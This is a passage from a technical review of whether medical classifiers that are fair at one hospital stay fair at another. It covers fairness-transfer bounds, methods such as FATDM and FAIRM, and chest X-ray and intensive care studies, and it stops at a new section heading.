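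The conditions are stricter than they look. Suppose that the model uses $A$ as an input, and take the equalised odds version. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a woman with inputs $v$ is ill are

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid v, a, s)}{P(Y=0 \mid v, a, s)} = \frac{P(v \mid Y=1, a)}{P(v \mid Y=0, a)} \times \frac{P(Y=1 \mid a, s)}{P(Y=0 \mid a, s)}$$

The third condition fixes the left-hand side, and the second fixes the first factor on the right. The last factor, the base odds in her group, therefore has to be the same in both hospitals. Among the things the model uses or predicts, only the group sizes can then change. Inputs the developer left out may shift in any way. The method therefore does not cover a hospital where the illness is more common among women, and a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites it as an example of a method that needs strong assumptions about the shift.

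If only the base rates change, as in the earlier examples, the second condition alone still ensures that equalised odds carries over, but the developer loses the guarantee about error.

Checking any of these conditions except the one for demographic parity requires labels from the target, so the graph has to come from knowledge of the field. Singh and colleagues prove that, for demographic parity and for equality of either error rate, their model has the lowest worst-case error of any fair model over the targets that satisfy the conditions.

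The same approach extends to counterfactual fairness. The developer uses only inputs that the sensitive attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly, and that satisfy $Y \perp S \mid V$. This may leave very few inputs, since sex or age influences most medical measurements.

### Bounds for hospitals that differ a little

Exact independence is rare, so developers want a bound on how much the fairness gap can grow when the inputs shift a little. *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) gives a practical reason to want such bounds: a general-purpose model has so many uses that testing its fairness in every domain is nearly impossible.

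The bounds share one argument. With error rates $r_d(a)$ for patients who have a given label, the triangle inequality turns the earlier split of the target gap into a limit:

$$|r_T(1) - r_T(0)| \le |r_S(1) - r_S(0)| + |r_T(1) - r_S(1)| + |r_T(0) - r_S(0)|$$

A group's error rate can't change between the source and target hospitals by more than the total variation distance between the group's input distributions at the two hospitals. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The published bounds replace it with distances that are easier to estimate or to reduce in training.

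Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, use a divergence that depends on the type of classifier. For the gap $\Delta$ in false-positive rates, their bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\Delta_T \le \Delta_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d}(T_0, S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d}(T_1, S_1) + 8\sqrt{\frac{2D \ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda_0 + \lambda_1$$

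- $\Delta_S$ is the gap in the source.
- $T_a$ and $S_a$ are samples of $m$ healthy patients from group $a$ in the target and the source. Half of $\hat{d}$ is the largest difference between the two samples in how often a pair of classifiers disagrees. NICO++ uses the same quantity to measure covariate shift, but for whole domains rather than for each group.
- The square root allows for sampling error. $D$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the type of classifier is.
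- $\lambda_a$ is the error, in source and target together, of the best single classifier for both. It can be zero here, because a classifier that calls everybody healthy is right about all healthy patients.

This bound gives small and large groups equal weight, whereas an ordinary distance between whole domains would barely change if only a small group changed. For equalised odds, Schumann and colleagues add the same terms for ill patients and require one classifier that is good in all four cells. Applying the simpler bound separately to healthy and ill patients avoids this requirement and gives a bound without the $\lambda$ terms.

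In a simulation with points in a plane, the bound was close to the true gap when the source and target were similar. But the plot leaves out the sampling term, which the paper describes as relatively small for large samples and simple classifiers. For straight-line classifiers, which have $D=3$, and 100 examples per sample, the term is about 4.8 at 95% confidence, while the gap itself can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 2.5 million examples per sample.

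Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization*, bound unfairness with the Jensen–Shannon distance. It compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between the groups' average scores among ill patients plus the same difference among healthy ones. For $N$ source domains and features $Z = \varphi(X)$, the bound is

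$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_T \le\; & \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \varepsilon_i + \sqrt{2}\,\min_i \sum_{y,a} d_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(P_T(X \mid y,a),\, P_i(X \mid y,a)\big) \\
& + \sqrt{2}\,\max_{i,j} \sum_{y,a} d_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(P_i(Z \mid y,a),\, P_j(Z \mid y,a)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The first term is the average unfairness in the source domains. The second is the distance from the target to the nearest source, measured on the raw inputs. The third is the largest distance between two source domains, measured on the features. Training can reduce the first and third terms. The second depends on the unseen target, so the developer cannot reduce or calculate it.

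This bound is correct, but often far too loose to use. If the new hospital prints its logo in the corner of every X-ray, the images from the two hospitals never overlap. Each of the four distances in the second term is then 1, and the term is $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$, although the unfairness $\varepsilon$ can't exceed 2. A model whose predictions don't depend on the logo may be exactly as fair as before, but the bound is just as loose for that model because it is calculated from the raw images.

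More ordinary shifts also give large values. If a single normally distributed measurement moves by half a standard deviation in each of the four cells, the second term is about 1.2. The bound also adds the changes in the two groups even when they partly cancel. In Yang and colleagues' test between two X-ray collections, the false-positive rate rose for both sexes. By the triangle inequality, the gap could have grown by as much as the sum of the two rises, 4.7 points, but it grew by about 3.

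For demographic parity, *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* describes a bound that uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points of one distribution must move to turn it into another. This distance is small if the only difference is that all the images are slightly brighter, even when the two sets don't overlap. The bound requires inputs from the target, so it belongs to domain adaptation. The survey states these results as if the distance alone limited the gap, but the source gap must be added, since a model that is unfair in one hospital is just as unfair in an identical one.

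In *Fair Domain Generalization* (2026), Lian, Hu and colleagues used information theory to bound both the expected error and the unfairness in an unseen domain. They built a training method on these bounds and tested it on images and text.

Even a loose bound can help researchers choose what to penalise during training. Schumann and colleagues add two penalties to the prediction loss, one for the fairness gap in the source and one for differences between source and target within each group. The second penalty needs some labelled target data. One test on census records used race as the source attribute and sex as the target attribute, and so did not involve a new place. With 50 labelled examples from each sex, the smallest gap in false-positive rates between men and women was 2.0 points with fairness penalties on both attributes, and 0.8 points when the penalty on differences was added. With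 1,000 examples, the smallest gap was 1.5 points without the added penalty and 2.0 with it, so in this test the penalty helped only when target data were scarce.

### FATDM: matching patients across domains

Pham and colleagues built FATDM (Fairness and Accuracy Transfer by Density Matching) to reduce the two terms that training can affect. In their theory, fairness transfers perfectly if $P(Z \mid Y, A)$ is the same in every source domain and the target is a mixture of those domains, because the equalised odds gap is then the same in the target as in each source. This requirement is Singh and colleagues' second condition, applied to learned features instead of raw inputs.

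Matching the features matters even for a mixture, because fairness in each hospital doesn't ensure fairness in the two combined. Suppose one hospital has 80 ill men and 20 ill women, and a model detects 90% of each group. Another has 20 ill men and 80 ill women, and the model detects 60% of each. Neither hospital has a gap between the sexes, but across both, the model detects 84 of the 100 ill men and 66 of the 100 ill women, a gap of 18 percentage points.

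But a mixture of known hospitals is a subpopulation shift. The theorem gives no guarantee for a hospital unlike any of the sources.

The usual way to match features is to train adversaries, as C-DANN does. Matching them for each label and each label-group combination would need many adversaries, and Pham and colleagues consider such training unstable. FATDM uses a two-stage method instead.

1. *Learn to translate images between domains.* One network takes an image from domain $i$ and produces a version that looks as if it came from domain $j$, with the same label. A second network does the same but keeps both the label and the group. If the domains are age bands, the second network might turn the X-ray of a 30-year-old man with an enlarged heart into that of a 70-year-old man with an enlarged heart. Pham and colleagues use StarGAN or CycleGAN, two existing methods for image translation.
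2. *Train the predictor.* For each image $x$, generate a translation $x'$ with the first network and $x''$ with the second. Then train the featuriser and classifier to minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{cls}} + \omega L_{\mathrm{fair}} + \gamma L_{\mathrm{inv}}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\mu(x) - \mu(x')\|^2 + \|\mu(x) - \mu(x'')\|^2\big]$$

$L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ penalises wrong predictions and $L_{\mathrm{fair}}$ penalises unfairness in the source domains. $L_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is small if an image and its translations have nearly the same features. Here $\mu(x)$ is the average feature vector for $x$.

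The theory assumes that an invertible translation can turn one domain's distribution into exactly the other's within each label and group, and that features are normally distributed with a fixed variance. A translation can match the distributions and still pair the wrong patients, for example a mild case in one age band with a severe case in another. The featuriser would then learn to ignore severity, even though severity is useful for diagnosis.

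Pham and colleagues tested FATDM on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For predicting an enlarged heart, the domains were four age bands and the groups were men and women. For predicting oedema (fluid in the lungs), the domains were copies of the images rotated by 0 to 60 degrees, and the groups were age bands. Every competing method also had a fairness penalty. Pham and colleagues varied the penalty's weight $\omega$, plotted error in the target domain against unfairness, and measured the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better.

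| Condition, fairness measure, error measure | ERM | Best other rival | FATDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, equalised odds, misclassification | 0.631 | 0.491 (G2DM) | 0.244 |
| Enlarged heart, equalised odds, 1 − AUROC | 0.558 | 0.609 (G2DM) | 0.094 |
| Enlarged heart, equal opportunity, 1 − F1 | 0.213 | 0.351 (IRM) | 0.274 |
| Oedema, equalised odds, misclassification | 0.393 | 0.330 (C-DANN) | 0.066 |
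| Oedema, equalised odds, 1 − AUROC | 0.340 | 0.255 (C-DANN) | 0.063 |

AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one. G2DM is another method that uses adversaries to align features. FATDM has the smallest area in 38 of the 40 comparisons by Pham and colleagues, although they write that it has the smallest throughout. One exception is the third row of the table, and in the other GroupDRO is very slightly ahead.

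The advantage is large, but the scale makes it hard to interpret. Pham and colleagues rescaled error and unfairness to run from 0 to 1, so an area of 0.094 can't be converted into a gap in percentage points. They tested a real shift between age bands and an artificial one created by rotating images, but all the images come from one Boston hospital, so neither tests what happens when the model moves to another hospital.

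More source domains didn't always help. On oedema, with the same total number of training images, both FATDM and ERM did best with two source domains and worst with three. Pham and colleagues suggest that adding a domain may bring the sources closer to the target but makes it harder for a model to be accurate, fair and invariant across all the sources.

### FAIRM: discarding features that vary

Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, aim for calibration rather than equal error rates. Their criterion, multi-calibration, limits the average error at each score in every environment $e$:

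$$\sup_{e}\,\sup_{\nu}\,\big|\mathbb{E}_e[\,Y - f(X) \mid f(X) = \nu\,]\big| \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0$ and the sexes as environments, this is calibration by group. To protect women within each hospital, a developer would again need every combination of hospital and sex. Even then, the error rates can differ, as the blood marker example shows.

FAIRM (Filtration-Assisted Invariant Risk Minimization) accepts a set of features $\varphi(X)$ only if two averages are the same in all training environments, for every function $u$ in the chosen class:

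$$\mathbb{E}_e[u(\varphi(X))\,Y] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_e[u(\varphi(X))^2]$$

Among the feature sets that pass, FAIRM chooses the one with the lowest squared error. To see why these two averages matter, expand the squared error of a predictor $w$ in environment $e$:

$$\mathbb{E}_e[(Y - w(\varphi(X)))^2] = \mathbb{E}_e[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_e[w(\varphi(X))\,Y] + \mathbb{E}_e[w(\varphi(X))^2]$$

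Only the first term can differ between environments, and it doesn't depend on $w$. The same predictor is therefore best in all of them, as IRM requires.

Extending this to unseen environments requires a diversity assumption, which is that any feature set that fails the test anywhere also fails it among the training environments. For example, if every training hospital uses the same brand of scanner, no amount of their data can show that a feature depends on the brand. Most methods benefit from training domains that resemble each other and the target, but FAIRM needs training domains that differ in every way that will matter in the unseen environments.

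Under this assumption, Li and Zhang prove that FAIRM has the lowest possible worst-case error over a specified family of environments. It is also perfectly calibrated in each environment if the chosen class contains the true average outcome for the accepted features. ERM and GroupDRO have neither guarantee. With finite data, FAIRM allows small differences in the two averages, and the extra error grows with this tolerance.

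For linear models, Li and Zhang give an algorithm that avoids testing every subset of inputs:

1. Split the data in two. In the first half, drop each input whose average product with the label varies between environments by more than sampling noise would explain.
2. For each remaining input, collect the others whose average product with it is stable. If the whole collection is stable, it becomes a candidate. Otherwise the input is a candidate on its own.
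3. Fit a linear model to each candidate, with a penalty that favours few inputs, and choose the one with the lowest error in the second half of the data.

With 20 inputs, this leaves at most 20 candidates instead of more than a million subsets. Li and Zhang report that FAIRM outperformed the methods it was compared with on synthetic data and on handwritten digits from MNIST.

The two constraints can remove useful predictors. In the earlier problem with the pollutant and the drug, IRM correctly keeps exposure, but FAIRM has to reject both exposure and dose because their variances differ between the hospitals. It would then predict the same value for every patient. These predictions would be useless to a doctor, even though they are calibrated on average.

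### Methods that separate content from style

Other methods try to divide an image into parts that the label depends on and parts that only reflect where the image came from. FEDORA, the method in *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously* (2023), learns content that stays the same under a transformation from one domain to another, and trains a fair classifier on it. Its bound uses the Jensen–Shannon distance and, like Pham and colleagues' bound, contains a term for the unseen target that training can't reduce. FLAIR also separates content from style, then removes information about the sensitive attribute from the content.

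*FEED* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) splits each image into content, style and sensitive factors. An outer pair of networks separates style from the rest, and an inner pair separates the sensitive factors from the content. Combining the content with randomly drawn style and sensitive factors gives new images from invented domains, on which the model also has to be accurate and fair. Training uses meta-learning to find starting weights that adapt quickly to a new domain from a few examples. If a hospital could supply those examples, the task would be domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation.

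FEED assumes that only the distributions of inputs and groups change between domains, and that the relation between an image and its label stays the same. The blood marker example shows that a new 30-point gap can appear even when this relation is stable. Any protection therefore has to come from the synthetic domains, and depends on how closely they resemble the real target.

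## Evidence from medical data

Real hospitals seldom meet any of these conditions exactly, so only experiments can show whether a model that is fair at one hospital stays fair at another. In one of the main experiments, a 2021 clinical benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found no method that was clearly both fairer and more accurate than ERM at an unseen site. In another, from 2024, Yang and colleagues found that removing demographic information from a model's features gave the smallest fairness gaps at unseen sites. These results seem to disagree, but they can both be right because the two teams trained their models to ignore different information.

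### When the link between sex and outcome reverses

Zhang and colleagues compared eight methods, including ERM, GroupDRO, IRM, V-REx and CORAL, on two kinds of data:

- Intensive care records of 30,680 patients from 200 US hospitals. The model uses the first 48 hours of data to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The Midwest, West and Northeast supply the training data, and the South is the target.
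- Chest X-rays. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert supply the training data, and PadChest, a collection from Alicante in Spain, is the target.

Each method was tried with ten random hyperparameter settings, the best was kept, and the whole procedure was repeated five times. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) was also trained on data from the target environment, to measure how much accuracy is lost in moving to an unseen environment.

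On the unmodified intensive care records, testing in an unseen region did not reduce performance. ERM trained on the other regions had an AUROC of 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a model trained there, so these regions are not a real test of generalisation. On X-rays, the loss in performance was large. For pneumonia, ERM scored 0.718 on PadChest, compared with 0.841 for a model trained on PadChest. CORAL reached 0.756, but it scored slightly lower than ERM (0.855 against 0.862) when the models had to predict eight labels at once.

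To study fairness, Zhang and colleagues removed patients from the intensive care data until the link between sex and death differed sharply between regions.

| Region | Used for | Men who die | Women who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest | Training | 80% | 5% |
| West | Training | 70% | 10% |
| Northeast | Training | 60% | 15% |
| None recorded | Validation | 30% | 30% |
| South | Target | 10% | 50% |

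A model that learns "men die more often" does well in training and badly in the South. After the removals, about 49% of the Southern patients who die are men, and so are about 90% of the survivors. If a model ranks every man above every woman and uses nothing else, its AUROC there is

$$0.49 \times 0.10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.49 \times 0.90 + 0.51 \times 0.10) \approx 0.30$$

which is far worse than the 0.5 of a coin toss. The change to the X-rays was milder. Pneumonia was more common in men in both training collections (20% against 2%, and 10% against 3%) but equally common in both sexes in the target, so relying on sex is useless there but doesn't reverse the ranking.

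The table shows the results for ERM when Zhang and colleagues chose the hyperparameters using source data. The gap is the true-positive rate for men minus the rate for women, in percentage points.

| Data | Sex as an input | AUROC | Gap | AUROC, trained on target | Gap, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | No | 0.766 | 24.9 | 0.886 | −17.9 |
| Intensive care | Yes | 0.652 | 53.0 | 0.896 | −36.9 |
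| X-rays | No | 0.640 | 31.0 | 0.840 | 2.2 |
| X-rays | Yes | 0.669 | 36.5 | 0.844 | 3.6 |

Giving the intensive care model the patient's sex made it much less accurate and doubled the gap. On X-rays, accuracy and the gap changed little, by about as much as they varied between repeats. One likely reason is that a network can infer a patient's sex from the X-ray anyway. Leaving sex out of the intensive care model didn't remove the gap, but the inputs still included height and weight, which partly reveal the patient's sex.

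The last column shows that local training data don't guarantee fairness. The intensive care model trained in the South is accurate and has a large gap in the other direction, because half of the women there die and the model uses that fact. On PadChest, where the illness is equally common in both sexes, the gap almost disappears.

None of the other seven methods solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues write that the few models with significantly smaller gaps than ERM were much less accurate. Some methods in their tables beat ERM on both measures, but by less than the spread between repeats. The largest such gains came when the model's inputs included the patient's sex and the team chose hyperparameters on the validation region. V-REx then had an AUROC of 0.718 and a gap of 39.9 points, compared with 0.689 and 52.6 for ERM. With five repeats, a modest real gain could easily go undetected.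 Still, a hospital should not install a model that detects 40 percentage points more of the dying men than of the dying women.

In another of their tests, the choice of validation data mattered more than the choice of method. They gave the intensive care model a misleading extra input that matched the outcome for 80% to 100% of patients in each training region but only 10% in the South. When hyperparameters were chosen on source data, ERM had an AUROC of 0.305 in the South and the best method 0.400. When they were chosen on the validation region, where the extra input was uninformative, ERM reached 0.678 and the best method 0.733. Developers will seldom have a validation site that exposes a misleading input so clearly, but this is a good reason to choose one that resembles the place where the model will be used.

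### From Boston to five other collections

Yang and colleagues trained their main models on one collection, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, and let the shifts be whatever they were. They combined four tasks (an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, and "no finding") with four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, twelve hyperparameter settings and three random seeds:

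$$4 \times 4 \times 6 \times 12 \times 3 = 3{,}456 \text{ models}$$

The methods were ERM, weight averaging, resampling so that every group appears equally often, GroupDRO, DANN and C-DANN. The last four used patient groups rather than hospitals, so DANN's adversary was trained to predict a patient attribute such as age.

In the Boston data, the rate at which ERM missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Some GroupDRO and DANN models closed that gap at a similar AUROC. Yang and colleagues plotted the Pareto front, the set of models for which no other model has both a smaller gap and a higher AUROC. It was steep, so a developer could make a model much fairer with only a small loss in AUROC. Unequal disease rates only partly caused the original gaps, since significant gaps remained after the team balanced the test set.

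They then tested the same models on the other five collections, from California, Maryland (two), Spain and Vietnam. For each of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, they correlated the models' results in Boston with their results elsewhere. The correlation for AUROC was high in every pair, as expected from accuracy on the line. For fairness gaps, the two examples they describe in detail had correlations of 0.98 (fluid around the lungs, by age) and −0.50 (a collapsed lung, by sex and race). Five of the 16 fairness-gap correlations were negative, and three were positive but below 0.5.

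Where the correlation is negative, the fairest model in Boston tends to be less fair elsewhere. The P value for the correlation of −0.50 implies a sample of about 30 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.73 to −0.17. Models on the Pareto front in Boston were also often not on the front in the other collections.

Half of the pairs had a correlation of 0.5 or more, so "fairness does not transfer" is too strong a summary. The comparison with accuracy is also slightly uneven, because AUROC uses every patient and needs no threshold. A fairness gap is a difference between two smaller groups, so it is noisier, and it depends on a threshold that Yang and colleagues set separately for each dataset. Noise pulls a correlation towards zero, which could explain some of the weak correlations but doesn't easily explain the clearly negative ones.

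Moving a model to a new environment can harm one group more than another, as the decomposition of the fairness gap showed, so a developer who works only on fairness in the source environment leaves part of the problem unaddressed.

### Choosing a model that stays fair

If the fairest model in Boston may not be the fairest in Hanoi, which one should a developer pick with only Boston's data? Yang and colleagues tested eight selection criteria as follows:

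1. Keep the models whose source AUROC is no more than 5% below that of the best ERM model.
2. Pick the one with the highest or lowest value of some measure on source data. One criterion picks the smallest fairness gap. Two others pick the model whose features reveal least about the patient's group.
3. Measure the chosen model's gap in a target collection, and subtract the gap of the fairest model there (the oracle choice).
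4. Average this excess over 42 combinations of target, task and attribute.

To measure how much a model's features reveal about age, race or sex, the study froze the trained network and fitted a logistic regression to predict each attribute from the features. In the Boston data, models whose features revealed more about an attribute also had larger gaps between groups, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five cases reported.

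Choosing the model whose features revealed least about demographic group gave a smaller average excess than choosing the one with the smallest source gap. A plausible reason is that a model can achieve a small source gap through a correction that only suits the source hospital. Suppose the X-ray technique in Boston makes disease harder to see in women, and the model learns to recognise women and raise their scores enough to close the gap. At a hospital with a different technique, the same correction creates a gap, as the cancelling coefficients did in Singh and colleagues' counterexample. A model that can't tell women from men can't make this correction. Another reason may be that the smallest measured gap among hundreds of models is partly due to chance.

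Yang and colleagues also compared the training methods, using the model with the smallest source gap from each. DANN had the lowest average excess in the targets. This result doesn't independently support the selection criterion, because DANN is the method that hides group information from the features, and both results come from the same 42 combinations. It is also a little surprising, because this measure comes from equalised odds, which corresponds to C-DANN in the theory set out earlier, while DANN corresponds to demographic parity.

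The reported P values for both findings are too small to come from comparing 42 results with 42 others. They are $9.6 \times 10^{-94}$ for the selection criterion (in the version that measures the accuracy of the group prediction) and $1.9 \times 10^{-117}$ for DANN against ERM. Yang and colleagues used a one-tailed rank-sum test, which could not give a P value below about $6 \times 10^{-25}$ even if every result on one side were smaller than every result on the other. They almost certainly compared the 1,000 bootstrap draws for each option, which are averages recalculated from resampled data.

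A test of that kind says little about other hospitals, because a researcher can make the P value as small as desired by asking the computer for more draws. It is possible to work backwards to something more useful. If $q$ is the share of pairs of draws in which the first option has the lower excess, and there are $n$ draws for each option, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{(q - \tfrac{1}{2})\, n^2}{\sqrt{n^2 (2n+1)/12}}$$

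With $n = 1{,}000$, a P value of $9.6 \times 10^{-94}$ corresponds to $z \approx 20.5$ and $q \approx 0.76$. The order was therefore reversed in about 24% of pairs. The share is about 20% for DANN against ERM, and about 41% for the other version of the encoding criterion, which uses the AUROC of the group prediction.

On this reading, the evidence favours hiding demographic information but is far from proof. A paired comparison within each of the 42 combinations might be more convincing, since it would remove the large differences between them. But the combinations are not independent either. Judging by the available labels, CheXpert supplies 16, three other collections supply 8 each and the last supplies 2, and every model came from Boston. A developer could reasonably use low encoding of demographic information to choose between models of similar accuracy, but would still need to test the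 chosen model at the new hospital.

### Which differences the training removes

Zhang and colleagues used regions and X-ray collections as the domains for every method. None of the methods required equal treatment of men and women, so a large gap between the sexes could remain, as in the earlier example of two hospitals with identical figures. Yang and colleagues instead used age, race or sex as the domains. Zhang and colleagues cite this difference in the choice of domains to explain why their results don't contradict Creager and colleagues' link between IRM and group sufficiency.

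The two studies agree that hiding group information can narrow the gap in the target. Removing sex from the inputs of the intensive care model hides this information less thoroughly than DANN does, but it still cut the gap from 53.0 to 24.9 points.

The two studies also differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues reversed a link that would rarely reverse so completely between real hospitals, and they trained on two or three sites. Yang and colleagues used natural shifts and trained on one site. Both studies tested GroupDRO, but on different data, and the groups were sites in one study and groups of patients in the other. Running one method both ways on the same patients would be a direct test. Until someone does this, the difference in what the methods equalise is the best explanation, and theory supports it.

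This advice has limits. Yang and colleagues note that some attributes affect disease directly, as sex does for breast cancer. A model that does not use them will be worse for everybody. Their fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores for "no finding".

### Changing the training images

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, changed the training data, whereas the previous two studies changed the training objective. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images, and specified the diagnosis each image should show. In some tests they also specified the patient's group or the hospital. They trained an ordinary classifier on the synthetic images, usually mixed with real ones. For example, if the real data contain few images of women with melanoma, the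 diffusion model can generate more.

They tried this on three kinds of image, and only some of the tests concern fairness in an unseen environment.

| Images | Source | Target | Groups compared | Generator saw target images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | Men and women | No |
| Skin photographs | United States | Australia, Colombia | Sex, age, skin tone | Yes, without labels |
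| Lymph node slides | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals | Hospitals, in the source only | No |

The X-ray test gives the clearest evidence. On the target data, the classifier trained on synthetic images had a 5.2% higher average AUROC than the baseline, and its AUROC gap between men and women was 44.6% smaller. Both figures are relative, so the second could mean a fall from 5 points to 2.8 or from 1 point to 0.55. Race was available only in the source data, where the gap between racial groups fell by 31.7%. Ktena and colleagues specified only the diagnosis when generating images for this test, so better balance between the sexes can't explain the improvement. Their classifier may have learned features that depend less on the source hospital.

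Equal AUROC is also a weaker requirement than equal error rates. If a model gives every woman a score 0.5 lower than a man in the same condition, it ranks ill women above healthy women as well as it ranks ill men above healthy men. The AUROC is then the same for both sexes, but a single threshold misses a larger share of ill women than of ill men.

The most striking results came from skin photographs. When the training data included at most 100 images from the under-represented sex, synthetic images raised the detection of three high-risk conditions in the Australian target data by 63.5% and cut the gap between the sexes to less than a seventh of its original size. But the generator's training data included unlabelled Australian images, so this is domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation. The sex with few training images was also the more common one in the Australian data, so any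 improvement for that group counts heavily in the overall score.

On the lymph node slides, from the same Camelyon17 data as in WILDS, combining synthetic images with random colour changes improved accuracy in the test hospital by 48.5% over the baseline, but by only 3.2% over colour changes alone. Colour changes, which take little compute, therefore produced about nine tenths of the gain.

Ktena and colleagues compared their method with other kinds of augmentation, pretraining and resampling, but not with DANN or GroupDRO, so their results don't show how it ranks against Yang and colleagues' preferred method. They also warn that a biased generator may make the classifier's bias worse. In their evaluation, dermatologists judged only half of the synthetic skin images good enough for a diagnosis. For those images, the dermatologists' first diagnosis was right 56% of the time, about the same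 as for real images.

In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) used a much simpler method. They rotated, sheared, shrank and bent the training images, with rotations of up to 90 degrees for chest X-rays, to try to destroy the cues that reveal a patient's group while leaving signs of disease visible. Their networks became worse at recognising demographic groups, and on chest X-rays the differences in error rate between groups fell by 5.45% for race, 13.94% for age and 22.22% for sex. These reductions are modest, but the method needs no demographic labels, so a hospital that has never recorded race could still use it.

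### Foundation models and the role of demographic encoding

Many developers now freeze a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from many images, and train a small classifier on top instead of training a whole network for each task. They can't retrain the frozen network to remove demographic information from its features, so it matters whether that information causes the fairness gaps.

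*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) suggests that features that encode race less strongly don't always give smaller gaps between groups. The study used MIMIC-CXR to train classifiers on features from different layers of RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays. A classifier could recognise race from the late layers with an AUROC of about 0.95 and from the early layers with 0.86 to 0.88, yet the early layers gave some of the largest differences between groups. The most accurate way of combining layers reduced the gap for some diseases and increased it for others.

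This appears to conflict with the correlations of up to 0.82 that Yang and colleagues reported for the same collection, but the two studies measured different things. Gupta and colleagues compared a few designs on one frozen network and measured gaps as differences in AUROC on a test set with balanced groups. Yang and colleagues compared many fully trained networks of one design and counted missed illness at a threshold. Early layers also carry less information about disease, so a large gap there may reflect a weak classifier more than a misuse of race. In either case, Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that developers should measure fairness directly for each task is sound.

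An intervention is better evidence than a correlation, and Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, carried one out. They took frozen features for 15,000 CheXpert patients and erased the information about sex, race and age that a linear classifier could use. The age-related gaps in missed illness became smaller. Since nothing else about the features changed, this is fairly direct evidence that the classifiers had been using demographic information in a way that harmed some age groups. It supports Yang and colleagues' account for age, at least within one hospital's data. Askari and Golnari fitted the erasure on all patients, including those in the test set, and describe it as a tool for analysis and not a method ready for use. (They also found that erasure did nothing for privacy, since it remained just as easy to tell whose records were in the training data.)

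Erasing information from the features may not be necessary. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied collapsed-lung models that rely on chest drains, the same misleading cue as the chest tubes described earlier. In their training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. An ERM model had an AUROC of 0.23 when tested only on the misleading cases, which were ill patients without a drain and healthy patients with one. Without changing the network, they then recalibrated its scores separately for patients with and without a drain, as if the illness were equally common in both groups. This raised the AUROC to 0.73.

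The features must therefore have already contained the signs of disease, which the classifier had combined with an assumption about how common the illness is among patients with drains. The test set has only 25 images of each kind, so the 0.73 has a margin of error of about 0.14, but the increase of 0.50 is much larger than that. However, the AUROC on the easy cases, where relying on the drain gives the right answer, fell from almost 1 to 0.73.

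Kina and Petersen suggest that the same correction might help with demographic groups, but their experiments concern drains. The analogy is imperfect because an illness may really be more common in old patients than in young ones, whereas a drain is no evidence of whether an undiagnosed patient is ill. If the rates do differ by age, treating them as equal would give the wrong probabilities, which is another case of the conflict between calibration and equalised odds. The method also requires knowing each new patient's group.

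Large-scale pretraining doesn't eliminate the gaps. In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025), one model had an F1 score of 71.1% for young men and 52.0% for young women, and fine-tuning made all but one of the models less fair. Results for brain scans are more encouraging. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), most differences between age, sex and race groups were small. The larger differences were mainly between scanner manufacturers, and one manufacturer's machines had produced most of the pretraining images. This difference between domains would become a difference between patient groups if hospitals in poorer districts used other manufacturers' scanners.

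These studies of foundation models measured fairness within one collection at a time, so they are more useful for explaining why gaps arise than for showing whether a small gap stays small in a new environment. Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, mapped the large public collections of medical images and found that a few countries supply most of them. Hospitals in other countries are therefore normally unseen environments for models trained on these collections.

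Published studies rarely test domain generalisation and group fairness together. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that classify ultrasound images of the fetus. In 27 studies, researchers tested the model at a centre that had supplied no training data, and accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. In 11 studies, they compared accuracy between groups of mothers, and 5 of those 11 found significant gaps of more than 5 percentage points. So at most 11 of the 78 studies could have tested fairness at an unseen centre.

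## Evidence from faces, census records and text

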